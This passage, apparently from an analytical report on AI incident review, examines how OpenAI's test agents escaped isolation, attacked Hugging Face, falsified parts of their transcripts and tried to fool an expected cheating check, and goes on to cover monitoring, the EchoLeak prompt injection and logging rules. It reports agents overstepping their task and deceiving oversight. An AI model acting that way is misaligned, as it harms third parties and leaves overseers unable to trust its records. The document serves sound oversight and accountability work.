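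All three kinds of factor contributed. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. Some of this training took place while the earlier message board and internet access existed. Some training tasks rewarded the model for getting round the limits of its environment, and OpenAI found that this behaviour increased during one of the training runs it examined. The warnings in May therefore concerned training as well as security, because every run that continued may have been teaching the model to repeat the behaviour.

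Task difficulty was a contextual factor. In OpenAI's version of the test, 198 of the 898 tasks were ones no model had solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were therefore about 47 times as likely to discuss a given unsolved task as a given solved one (93/198 against 7/700). Wijk and colleagues report that ExploitGym's developers estimate 30–40% of its targets are impossible to attack in the intended way. Agents that couldn't succeed honestly and couldn't give up started looking for another way to pass.

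The agents also misunderstood how OpenAI would mark them. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the correct answers, and could have scored full marks by submitting them. They didn't, because they had read the paper describing the test and expected a second check for cheating. Much of what they did next was an attempt to deceive this check, which OpenAI hadn't set up. Several agents also wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and carried on. Those agents knowingly went ahead, whereas it is still unclear whether Copilot did so or misunderstood.

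The on-call staff's advice on 27 June doesn't fit well into any of the three classes. Ezell and colleagues describe an aviation scheme with a separate level for supervision, and a review of this incident needs one too.

### What each party could see

| | Evidence | Could show | Could not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Its own server records | Which of its systems the intruders entered and which credentials they took | What OpenAI had asked the agents to do, or what had happened in earlier tests |
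| OpenAI | Alerts, server records, transcripts and training runs | The earlier warnings, its staff's responses, and how training had rewarded similar behaviour | Much about Hugging Face's side until the two companies spoke |
| METR and Redwood | About 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board | How many agents took part and the reasons they wrote down | Why OpenAI's staff let the tests continue, or how the behaviour arose in training |

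Neither Hugging Face's records nor OpenAI's were enough on their own to reconstruct the incident. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and had also found the name of OpenAI's package server.

The accounts also differ on why the agents did it. OpenAI describes an attempt to find or steal solutions to the tasks, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. They used a model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' attempts. The scorer was classified as the main interest for about 60% and solutions for about 30%. The investigators hadn't checked these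 classifications in detail and found the two motives hard to separate, so the accounts differ in emphasis. The difference still affects the remedy, because hiding the answers better would do little about agents that already had them and were worried about the scoring.

No party has explained why the attack faded. A large share of the agents, including those coordinating the attack, stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July, more than a day before Hugging Face finished shutting out the rest. Wijk and colleagues suspect some outside process ended them, but don't know which.

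### Continuing after the warnings

The decision on 27 June to let the test continue counts as an approval, and it looks hard to defend. A monitoring tool had detected an agent scanning the internal network. The responders traced this to the hacking test and found that agents were using the package server to leave each other messages and to reach other machines. These agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, so the responders already had evidence that the isolation had failed. They apparently didn't know that agents had gained administrator access the day before.

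The staff may reasonably have expected an agent in a hacking test to scan a network, and they may not have heard that another team had seen agents reach the internet in May. A blameless report should include the staff's reasons even if it leaves out their names, but OpenAI gives only their advice, so a reader can't tell whether they judged the risk small or never considered it.

Suppose a pause would have cost OpenAI $50,000 in delayed work, and a break-in at another company would do $10 million of harm. By the threshold from the first section, pausing is worthwhile if the chance of a break-in is above 50,000 / 10,050,000, or about 0.5%. Both dollar figures are invented, but the harm would have to be far smaller, or the pause far more expensive, for continuing to be the obvious choice.

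OpenAI acknowledges in its report that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response "with the benefit of hindsight". That is too generous about 27 June, because the responders had found the message board at the time. According to the report, this information hadn't reached the leaders responsible for incident response when staff rebuilt the server on 5 and 6 July. The leaders were also unaware of what the agents' communication meant. One group had seen the internet access, another had seen the message board, and the people repairing the server treated the problem as a software flaw.

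Seen that way, the restart on 7 July was more reasonable than the advice in June. Staff had removed the shared password, blocked the route the agents had used, and told the server's maker about the flaw. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed on 6 July, which suggested that the repair worked but also that agents would keep trying. The agents had by then found more than one way through the server, and by just after midnight UTC on 8 July they had found another.

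OpenAI could have restarted more cautiously, by starting with a few agents, leaving out the tasks nobody had ever solved, or cutting the agents off from the package server. After 20 July it removed the server from that environment altogether. OpenAI doesn't say how doing so on 7 July would have affected the testing, and some tests need to install software. But it had just found that the agents it was testing had gained administrator-level access, which was a good reason to accept a slower test.

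### Running with safeguards reduced

OpenAI ran the test without the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber requests. This was reasonable in itself, because ExploitGym requires a model to write attacks. Working classifiers would have blocked the test, and OpenAI would have measured its filter instead of its model's capability. But without them, the safety of the test depended entirely on the agents staying inside their environment.

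The case for reducing oversight is much weaker, because a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning and alerts a person, without blocking anything, leaves the measured ability unchanged. OpenAI already used such monitoring, but says it had concentrated on agents that write code for its staff rather than on research tests. It therefore watched those coding agents more closely than the agents in research tests, including those it had deliberately freed from other safeguards.

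In an experiment run after the incident, which it calls preliminary, OpenAI found that the instructions and software surrounding its commercial coding agent can cut the tendency to attack outside systems to under 1% of its level in the test. The result is a good reason to change the set-up now, but it can't show that the original choice of instructions was unreasonable.

### The agent that declined

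Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused to take part. It inferred that another agent had uploaded malicious material to Hugging Face, called this malicious activity in its reasoning, and decided to avoid it.

This refusal was reasonable regardless of how the attack ended. The instructions allowed agents to use only one specified flaw in one specified target. The company at risk had no part in the test, and refusing would at worst mean a failed task. Another agent recognised that the attack was out of scope but continued, giving its reason as "task impossible, peers doing it". Both agents had much the same information about whether they had permission, so ignorance can't excuse the second.

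The refusal didn't protect Hugging Face, because hundreds of other agents went ahead. A reviewer might also ask why the agent that refused didn't tell anyone. The investigators searched all the transcripts and found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did. Some wrote that reporting wasn't their task or that they had no user to notify. None looked for a way to report, though OpenAI could have given them an obvious one.

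One refusal is not good evidence that an agent is generally well behaved. The agent that found the first working Hugging Face credentials also vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner from a compromised account, because it considered that social engineering. It should have stopped well before that point.

The record also doesn't show how rare refusals were. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. The others, up to 53 agents, may have refused, been busy with something else, or run out of time. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, but the main set of transcripts covered only those that used the message board, so it might be missing agents that noticed the board and left it alone.

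### Would the later monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI claims that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers early on 11 July, so the alert would have come by early on 10 July. This is plausible because agents had by then been openly discussing how to cheat for more than a day, and a monitor that reads their reasoning would have had thousands of chances to detect this.

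But OpenAI is testing the monitor on the incident that prompted it to expand the monitoring. It says hindsight helped it improve its searches of old transcripts for this kind of behaviour. If the live monitor benefited from the same work, it still needs to be tested on attacks its designers haven't seen, as Apollo Research did with auto mode.

OpenAI also gives no false alarm rate. Suppose the monitor checks 50,000 ordinary runs a day and wrongly alerts someone about 0.1% of them. That is 50 false alarms a day, which would take 25 hours of staff time at half an hour each. People who get that many alerts may start dismissing them, just as people in Anthropic's experiment refused fewer dangerous commands after many prompts.

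OpenAI's existing tools raised alerts on 27 June and 5 July, but the tests continued after the first alert and restarted two days after the second. Its new rule for responding to alerts may therefore matter more than its new monitor. Staff are now expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. Under that rule, the June test should have stopped, because the responders had confirmed that the activity was real.

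OpenAI's second piece of evidence does come from an experiment, though a preliminary one. The company ran the reviewing model from its commercial coding agent on some of the recorded runs, and in each one the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. That may still not be enough when hundreds of agents share their discoveries, because a single missed action can give all the other agents a way in.

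### How independent was the outside investigation?

Much of the criticism of the METR and Redwood report concerns what OpenAI allowed it to cover. The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to examine: which models were involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had contributed. The report covered 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later.

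That left out the warnings in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. These omissions cover almost all of the human decisions discussed above. Wijk and colleagues saw one transcript from before the server was rebuilt, and they could not check OpenAI's report before it came out. The only account of the 27 June advice and the 7 July restart comes from the company that made the decisions.

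Critics have also objected to OpenAI's control over the text, which let it remove any non-public information except a general description of the terms. Wijk and colleagues say that, apart from redactions they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. As when a judge inspects documents privately, someone outside the company at least saw the redacted material. But the usual reason given for a redaction is just "IP" (intellectual property), which gives readers little to dispute, like an agency's bare claim of an exemption before *Vaughn*. OpenAI also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, although the investigators' private version had more than 100.

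The investigators disclose that they took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. They also write that they were aware a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some judgement calls in drafting and editing. They stand by their conclusions. The argument for blameless review also applies to a company, which will say less if it expects to suffer for it, although an employee in a blameless review doesn't get to edit the findings.

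The investigators' access did improve. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit and supplied transcripts selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators found that these contained only a minority of the relevant activity, roughly 30% by OpenAI's own estimate. OpenAI invited them back twice, bringing the total to six days, and provided a much fuller set of transcripts. In a final check, they traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that had produced them. They did not discover until the last visit that some agents had successfully falsified parts of their own records.

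Wijk and colleagues had to read most of this material with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious code change with a harmless description. They didn't catch it lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had. They also couldn't question the main model, because OpenAI had restricted access to it. Ezell and colleagues recommend giving investigators of serious incidents secure access to the same model version.

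Some critics want investigations more like those of air crashes, run by a neutral body that chooses its own questions, controls its own report, and has a legal right to enter once an incident is serious enough. The investigators themselves consider their visit an excellent precedent and praise OpenAI for being forthcoming. Both views can be right, because the report reveals far more about the agents than OpenAI had to disclose but can't establish whether OpenAI's staff acted reasonably, a question OpenAI had excluded.

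### A late discovery and a mass refusal

OpenAI discovered its agents' role in the break-in at Hugging Face nine days after the break-in started. Other companies have taken longer to tell the public. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during security tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). One of the models had published malicious software that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic had configured the tests wrongly, and the earliest took place in April, three or four months before the disclosure.

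As with the gas supplier's unconnected identity check, the developer may have been the only one to make an unreasonable decision. That depends on whether the models had good reason to think everything they could reach was part of the exercise, or had noticed signs that the targets were real. Transcripts might show which was the case, but a count of breached organisations can't.

Large-scale wrongful refusals get much less attention. In June 2025, TechCrunch reported that Facebook had suspended thousands of groups, many of them about harmless subjects such as parenting, pets and bargains. Administrators received notices of violations such as nudity or terrorism-related content. Meta told TechCrunch that a "technical error" had affected some groups and that it was fixing the problem. Many administrators suspected faulty AI moderation, but Meta didn't explain the error in its statement.

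Some administrators advised each other not to appeal and to wait for Meta to restore the groups in bulk. The appeal figures therefore left out wrongful suspensions of groups whose administrators followed that advice. Meta could have counted and explained these mistakes only in an incident report. A useful report would have included how many groups Meta suspended, when its staff first noticed, and whether a person could have stopped the suspensions sooner.

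OpenAI and the outside investigators together published more than 100 pages about Hugging Face. Anthropic's disclosure identified the models involved and gave the number of organisations, while Meta's statement to TechCrunch was two sentences long. Three cases don't establish a rule, but they fit the idea that companies explain themselves mainly when another organisation has been harmed and can say so publicly.

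Public databases of AI incidents can't make up for this, because they rely largely on news articles and voluntary reports. Ezell and colleagues give the example of two crashes involving the same self-driving car. One followed unexpected braking and the other a misread stop sign, but a database that records only the type of harm and a broad technical cause could list them as the same event. The Facebook suspensions would present the same problem, because "technical error" could mean a bad classifier, a wrong threshold, or a correct decision applied to the wrong list of groups, and each would lead to a different verdict on whoever approved it.

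### The alerts that came to nothing

Even a complete report on Hugging Face would leave out the tests that staff allowed to continue after an alert and that ended without harm. The number of such tests partly determines whether the advice of 27 June was a bad policy or a single bad decision.

The file on a test that led to a break-in would look the same whether it was the only one to go wrong among 20 tests that staff let continue after similar alerts or among 2,000. At the invented costs above, pausing is worthwhile if the chance of a break-in exceeds about 0.5%. One break-in in 20 tests is a rate of 5%, so staff should have been pausing them all. One in 2,000 is a rate of 0.05%, so pausing every time would have cost ten times as much as it saved.

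One incident is also too few to estimate precisely how often such a rare event happens. But OpenAI could learn a good deal by randomly sampling alerts that its staff had dismissed and following each test to its end. In some of those tests, agents may have escaped their limits, found nothing useful and done no damage. Those dismissals would still count as bad approvals, although nobody outside the company would have had a reason to ask about them.

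## Reconstructing a decision from its logs, and from gaps in them

OpenAI can follow up on the alerts its staff dismissed only if it kept the activity logs of the tests involved. A good log records what a system received and did, so a reviewer doesn't have to infer this from the outcome. Many logs lack the details reviewers need, and companies delete others before anyone asks for them.

### What a useful log contains

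Ezell and colleagues list the information investigators need after an AI incident and match each item to the causes it can reveal. User prompts and outside material, such as web pages, help to identify contextual factors. Records from the software around the model help to identify system factors. The model's reasoning traces, its actions, and the log's times and identifiers can help with both, and also with cognitive errors. The table applies this approach to refusals, approvals and masking:

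| Reviewer's question | Field that answers it | What is lost without it |
|---|---|---|
| What did the system see? | The request, files, retrieved records and tool results, exactly as the model received them | Whether it decided badly or had bad information |
| Which system was running? | Versions of the model, prompt and surrounding software, with their settings | Any chance of a faithful replay |
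| Which rule applied? | Policy version and the date it took effect | Whether the decision broke the rule in force |
| Which component decided? | A separate entry for each check, filter and model, including checks that didn't run | Which part to fix |
| How close was the decision? | Score and threshold | Whether it was a close call or a clear one |
| What did the system mask? | The position of each mask and the rule behind it, with the original stored elsewhere | Whether each mask was needed |
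| What had happened before? | Earlier attempts, blocks and retries | Whether this was a first attempt or a way round a block |
| Who overrode the decision? | The person's role, the time, the reason, and the decision before and after | Whether to question the software or the employee |

The system's input is often the hardest part of a decision to recover. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, point out that an agent's instructions can come from the designers of a test, the software around the model and the model's provider, so there may be no one who has the complete text. The gas supplier would have the same difficulty if it wrote its own prompt, bought the assistant from a software company and rented the model from a third firm.

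The log should also distinguish what the system read from what it could have read. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes recording the specific passages that entered the model's context. If a customer's file contained a fraud warning that the assistant never retrieved, the warning can't have been its reason for refusing her.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) would also log the plans an agent rejected and the influence of the information it retrieved. Under its proposal, developers would build the logging, and the organisations that use the agent would protect the logs. If several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them should keep the agents' records consistent.

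A single missing field can make a large log useless for a particular question. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calls compliance "undecidable" if every relevant entry lacks a field that the rule depends on. Suppose the supplier requires an identity check before every release. If the log has no field for identity checks, a million entries about released records can't show whether any release complied.

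An empty field is ambiguous too. If the log contains no identity check for a request, the assistant may have skipped the check or the log may have failed to record it. Nian and colleagues treat this as an unsolved measurement problem and suggest marking when each stage starts and ends. The supplier could also have the assistant write "identity check not run" whenever it skips one.

Kirgis and colleagues found that reading logs can change a verdict considerably. They studied a test in which AI agents act as airline customer-service staff, looking up bookings and following a written policy. On average, the 13 agents got 20.8% of the tasks right in all five attempts. But reading the logs helped reveal that 25 of the 50 tasks were faulty. Nine conflicted with the policy, eight gave ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or marking errors. Without those tasks, the average rose to 40.0%.

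The logs also showed bad approvals that weren't apparent from the scores. Two models had similar scores, but persistent customers could get one to approve a credit, refund or upgrade against policy about four times as often as the other.

### One refusal with a full log and with one line

Suppose a customer asks the gas supplier for her record, the assistant refuses, and she appeals. The full log contains:

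| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 3 March, 14:02 |
| Request | Her full record, from a new e-mail address and a phone number on file |
| Identity check | Run and passed |
| Versions | Model 4.1, prompt 7, policy 11 |
| Deciding component | Fraud filter |
| Score and threshold | 0.62; refuse at 0.60 or above |
| Masking | None; nothing sent |
| Override | None |

The supplier's policy archive shows that policy 12 replaced policy 11 on 1 March. The new policy raised the threshold to 0.80 for people who pass the identity check and have a phone number on file.

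Now suppose the log contains only "3 March, 14:02, denied". Most of what a reviewer could have concluded is gone:

| Conclusion | Full log | Time and "denied" |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier turned down a request at 14:02 | Yes | Probably |
| Policy 12 was in force | Yes, from the archive | Yes, from the archive |
| She had passed the identity check | Yes | Unknown |
| The refusal broke policy 12 | Yes | Unknown |
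| The fraud filter decided, using an outdated policy | Yes | Unknown |
| It was a close call under the old threshold | Yes | Unknown |
| No employee overrode the decision | Yes | Unknown |

With the full log, the reviewer can see that the filter correctly applied the policy it had. The supplier made the unreasonable decision by leaving the old policy running after 1 March. Retraining the language model would not help, because the model didn't make the decision. The supplier can also search for other customers who passed the check from a known phone number and scored between 0.60 and 0.80, and offer them their records without waiting for them to appeal.

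Even the full log doesn't prove who she was, since a thief could have passed the same check.

With only the short entry, the reviewer can't be sure that "denied" means a refusal. It could refer to an expired login, a database fault or an employee's decision. Short entries are still useful in bulk. If policy 12 should have halved refusals, but the log shows about 90 a day both before and after 1 March, something probably went wrong with the change. The reviewer would then know where to look, but still wouldn't know what happened to this customer.

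### Why the cause of EchoLeak is still unknown

The public facts about EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, show that Copilot's safeguards together let hidden instructions in an email extract confidential data, but not which safeguard failed or why.

The filter logs might show whether a filter scored the hidden instructions as harmless, scored them just below its threshold, or never examined them. The full text the model received would show whether the software had marked the email as outside material. The reasoning trace might show whether the model had recognised the instructions as suspicious.

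These possibilities lead to different verdicts. If the software presented the email as if the user had typed it, the model might have acted reasonably on the information it had by following the instructions, and the software's design would be at fault. If the email was clearly labelled as outside material and the model had noted that it looked malicious, the model's decision would be much harder to defend.

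Microsoft has since fixed the flaw, so testing today's Copilot wouldn't reproduce the original decision. Ezell and colleagues note that investigators would need the change log as well as the activity logs to judge whether the fix was adequate. A filter that blocks the reported email might still miss a differently worded one.

### Logs that expire before anyone complains

Ezell and colleagues report that in May 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers zero data retention, under which the developer stores nothing unless the law requires it. Developers change these terms, so a reviewer needs the ones that applied when the system made the decision.

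Article 20 of the Digital Services Act gives users of online platforms in the EU at least six months to complain about a decision. People might need about as long to contest other automated decisions. If complaints arrived evenly over six months, a company that deleted its logs after 30 days would still have them for about one complaint in six. People probably complain sooner on average, which would raise the share, but the victim of a wrongful approval may not learn of it for a year.

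Keeping flagged cases longer also skews the surviving records towards cases the system caught. A fraud that it detected may stay on file for two years, while one that it wrongly approved looks like an ordinary request and is deleted after 30 days.

A log can still exist when the developer retains nothing. The gas supplier could have a zero-retention agreement with its model provider and still keep its own copy of each request and answer. But it might be unable to recover the provider's internal filter scores, so it couldn't always tell which component had refused.

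### Running the decision again

If the inputs survive, the supplier can replay them to see whether the system makes the same decision. This works best on the exact version that made the original decision, but the supplier may not know which version that was. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a tool for recording agents' runs, points out that providers can change a model's weights, or which model handles a request, without notice. It calls running an agent again "a new experiment, not a reproduction". This is partly an argument for using the tool, but the problem exists independently of it.

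The supplier can look for unannounced changes by sending the model the same 200 labelled requests every day. If the model refuses about 10 of them each day through Tuesday and about 40 each day from Wednesday, the provider has probably changed something. The test can't recover the old version, but a jump like this gives the reviewer reason not to treat a replay on Thursday as evidence of how the model behaved on Monday.

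Replays also vary because language models usually generate text partly at random. Ezell and colleagues recommend recording the settings that control this, including the random seed, which determines the sequence of random choices. A hosted model may still give different answers with the same settings, so reviewers need more than one replay.

The supplier can test a refusal by replaying the request, say 20 times. If the assistant refuses every time, the original refusal was probably typical of that version. If it refuses 10 times, two customers with identical requests can get opposite answers, which is a fault in the system whichever answer is right. If it never refuses, the version or the inputs may have changed, but the difference could also be due to chance. An assistant that refused this request 14% of the time would have about a 5% chance of approving it 20 times in a row.

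The assistant's tools must also be in the same state as when it made the original decision. If a clerk added the customer's phone number to her account after the refusal, the replayed assistant will have information that the original lacked. Ezell and colleagues therefore want developers to record the state of each tool before, during and after the assistant uses it. The supplier should also use a dummy e-mail system for the replay, or a replayed approval could send the record to a thief a second time.

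### Logs that hide the evidence

A supplier that masks its logs to protect customers may also remove the facts in dispute. Suppose the log reads "date of birth given: [DATE]; date on file: [DATE]; no match". The customer may have typed the wrong day, or the assistant may have read 03/04 as 3 April when she meant 4 March. The refusal might be reasonable in the first case and is much less so in the second, but the masked log is the same in both.

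Redacted logs are particularly awkward when the dispute is about masking. If the supplier cleans its logs with the same tool that prepares records for analysts, the tool may hide the same postcodes in both. The log will then match the faulty output, and the reviewer will have no unmasked record to compare them with.

Some designs store a hash instead of the private text. A hash is a short code calculated from the text, and changing even one letter normally produces a different code. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) proposes hashing what an agent sends to a tool and what it gets back, so that the log holds less private data. The supplier can hash the customer's own copy of her original message and check that it matches the log, but can't recover the text from the hash if nobody has kept a copy.

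Hashing also protects short or predictable data poorly. There are only about 36,500 dates in a century, so anyone who stole the log could quickly hash all of them and find the customer's date of birth. Mixing a secret key into the calculation prevents this, but the supplier then has to protect the key.

### Reasoning traces that give the wrong reason

Ezell and colleagues caution that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced its answer, so a reasoning trace may not explain a decision. Traces are still useful, and Ezell and colleagues cite a test in which an OpenAI agent wrote out its plan to cheat by skipping some checks on its code. The same research found that penalising models for such thoughts during training can teach them to hide the behaviour instead of stopping it.

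A reviewer can test a stated reason by changing it and replaying the request. Suppose the assistant's trace attributes a refusal to a mismatched date of birth. The supplier runs three versions of the request, 100 times each:

| Version of the request | Refusals out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Original | 90 |
| Date of birth corrected | 88 |
| Only the surname changed, in the request and on the account | 12 |

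In this invented example, the surname matters far more than the date of birth, so the trace is misleading. The test shows how the assistant tends to behave but doesn't establish what happened in the original run. It is still good evidence that the assistant follows an unreasonable policy in practice, and the supplier could have obtained that evidence even if there had been no trace.

The weight a trace deserves also depends on its content. If the assistant wrote that it hadn't checked the requester's identity and then sent the record, the trace is strong evidence against the approval, particularly if the log also shows no check. If it wrote that it had checked carefully, a reviewer should look for the check itself.

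### Records that the system could change

A log is weaker evidence if the system under review could have edited it. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%, and expected the true share to be somewhat higher. As far as they could see, all the falsification was on a small scale.

One safeguard is to record the system's actions separately from its own account of them. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* describes a design in which an agent writes its own account while three other programs record its tool use, commands and file changes. Another program afterwards scores how well the two records agree. If the agent's account includes an identity check but the separate record shows no call to the identity service, the reviewer should believe the separate record.

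This works only if the assistant can't access the programs that record its actions. Even then, the records can show that the assistant skipped the check, but not why.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act will require logs for high-risk systems, but the EU has postponed most of these duties. In the table, "listed uses" are the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and "products" are systems built into goods that already have their own EU safety laws.

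| Article | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Systems must be able to record events automatically | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for products |
| 19 | Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months | Same dates |
| 26 | Organisations using the systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months | Same dates |
| 73 | Providers must report serious incidents to the authorities | 2 August 2026 |

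The later dates come from the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which explains that technical standards and national enforcement arrangements weren't ready in time. The law took effect on 27 July 2026, and the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas summarises it in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The *Article 73* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu still gives 2 August 2026 for incident reporting.

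A provider must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. Between August 2026 and December 2027, a provider could have to report an incident without having been required to keep the logs that would explain it. Providers might also argue that Article 73 has little effect yet, because the rules on high-risk systems don't apply until later.

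Draft guidance on Article 73 would protect some of the evidence needed to replay a decision. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, a provider that wanted to change the system during an investigation in a way that might affect later analysis would have to tell the authorities. A company that wants to fix a dangerous fault at once could save a copy of the old version first.

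*Article 12*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the EU AI Act's logging rules, gives three purposes for the logs: identifying risks or major changes, monitoring systems after sale, and monitoring their operation. Helping a person contest a decision isn't one of them, so a log could comply with the Act and still omit the score or policy version that person needs. Authorities can obtain the provider's logs, as datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* explains, but the affected person would have to rely on other rights to get them.

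According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, an organisation has to keep only the logs under its control, which may exclude those on a model provider's servers. It must keep them for at least six months unless other laws, particularly those on personal data, provide otherwise.

EU data protection law requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. A supplier that logs 1,000 requests a day would hold about 30,000 if it kept them for 30 days and 182,000 if it kept them for six months. The longer log would help more people to appeal, but a thief would get about six times as many requests. Everyone in the log bears that risk, although the customers most likely to need the log are a small minority.

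### Keeping enough to review a decision

The supplier could reduce this conflict by keeping a short decision record after it deletes the full log. The record would include the time, versions, deciding component, score, threshold, identity-check result and any override, but not the customer's message or account details. *Clawed and Dangerous* gives an example with the policy version and a hash of the information behind the decision. In the worked example, such a record would be enough to show that the fraud filter had used an outdated policy.

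A compact record wouldn't be enough to replay a decision, and reviewers can't use it to answer questions its designers didn't anticipate. If customers later allege that the assistant treats foreign surnames differently, reviewers can't confirm it from a record without names. Someone could still be identified by combining a compact record with other data, so the supplier would also have to set a date for deleting it.

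Reversible masking keeps more evidence. The supplier replaces each name with a code such as "Customer 4417" and stores the key to the codes in a separate system. A reviewer can follow one customer through the log without knowing who she is, and ask a second employee to reveal her name if the case depends on it. Kirgis and colleagues similarly recommend anonymising transcripts and giving access only to independent evaluators. But the key is also sensitive, and if the supplier deletes it to protect a customer, nobody can reverse the masking.

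Another option is to suspend deletion when somebody appeals. This hold should cover the appellant's request, the policy, the versions and some similar decisions, because the reviewer may need them for comparison. It keeps far less data than a six-month log of everything, but it can't save what the supplier has already deleted. Letting customers start a hold with one click, before they write an appeal, would save more records.

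Since appeals reveal few wrongful approvals, the supplier should also keep a small random sample of every kind of decision. Saving 1% of the 1,000 daily requests would add about 1,800 requests over six months, enough for a rough audit, and would expose far fewer customers than keeping the full log.

Tamper-evident storage helps to show whether anyone has changed what remains. Nian and colleagues describe four levels of protection:

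- Anyone with access can change the log without leaving a trace.
- The log accepts new entries but doesn't allow anyone to delete or reorder old ones.
- Each entry includes a hash of the one before, forming a chain.
- The system also signs entries digitally, so that an outsider can verify them.

In a hash chain, changing "denied" to "approved" in entry 500 changes that entry's hash, which then no longer matches the copy stored in entry 501. Somebody who controls the whole log could recalculate every later hash, so the supplier should regularly send the latest hash to an outside party. A forger would then have to change the outside party's copy too.

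In a test by Nian and colleagues, checking actions beforehand and writing tamper-evident records typically added 8.3 milliseconds. That delay is trivial for an assistant that takes seconds to answer, so the main burdens are managing the keys and handling deletion requests. Removing a customer's entry would break the chain of records, but the supplier can avoid this by storing her details elsewhere and putting only a keyed hash in the chain.

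Tamper-evident storage cannot show that an entry was true when it was written. If the assistant records an identity check that never happened, the storage will preserve the false entry.

### What to conclude when the record is missing

A reviewer should start with records that survive outside the log. The supplier may have an archive of its policies, the model provider may have a list of changes, and the customer may have her original message. Nian and colleagues report that, in controlled experiments, they partly recovered information about responsibility even without conventional logs. A replay on the closest available version can also show whether a refusal was likely, but the reviewer shouldn't present it as a record of what happened.

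The evidence that survives depends on the kind of decision. A released document can prove that masking missed a customer's name, but checking whether a black bar was needed requires the original. A leaked record proves that a person or system released it, but not whether the assistant checked the requester's identity. After a refusal, the customer usually has only the refusal message.

Like a Vaughn index prepared for court, an explanation that the supplier writes after the appeal may not give the original reason for the decision.

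What a reviewer can infer from a missing log also depends on why it is missing. Suppose half of all contested refusals were unreasonable. If the supplier loses 20% of the logs for both reasonable and unreasonable refusals, the chance that a refusal with a missing log was unreasonable is still 50%. If it loses 40% of the logs for unreasonable refusals and 10% of those for reasonable ones, the chance rises to 80%. Routine deletion after 30 days is closer to the first case. Deletion after the appeal arrived, in breach of a hold, would give the reviewer grounds to suspect the second.

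A supplier that never recorded its identity checks may also have made an unreasonable decision when it designed the log, since keeping a compact record would have taken little effort. That finding is about the supplier's record-keeping and doesn't establish that any particular refusal was wrong.

When the record is missing, the customer still needs an answer. The reviewer can rule for her because the supplier is responsible for the missing record. Such a ruling is like a default decision by a dispute body and shouldn't count as a proven error. The supplier should list the case as undetermined in its statistics, since counting it as correct would reward poor record-keeping.

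One customer's log entry contains only a time and the word "denied", so a fair finding would be that the supplier apparently turned down her request at 14:02 on 3 March. Policy 12 set the higher threshold for her if she had passed the identity check, but the supplier can't show whether she passed or what she scored. It has therefore failed to show that the refusal was reasonable, but it may have been. The supplier should check her identity again, decide her request under the current policy, and start recording the result of every check.
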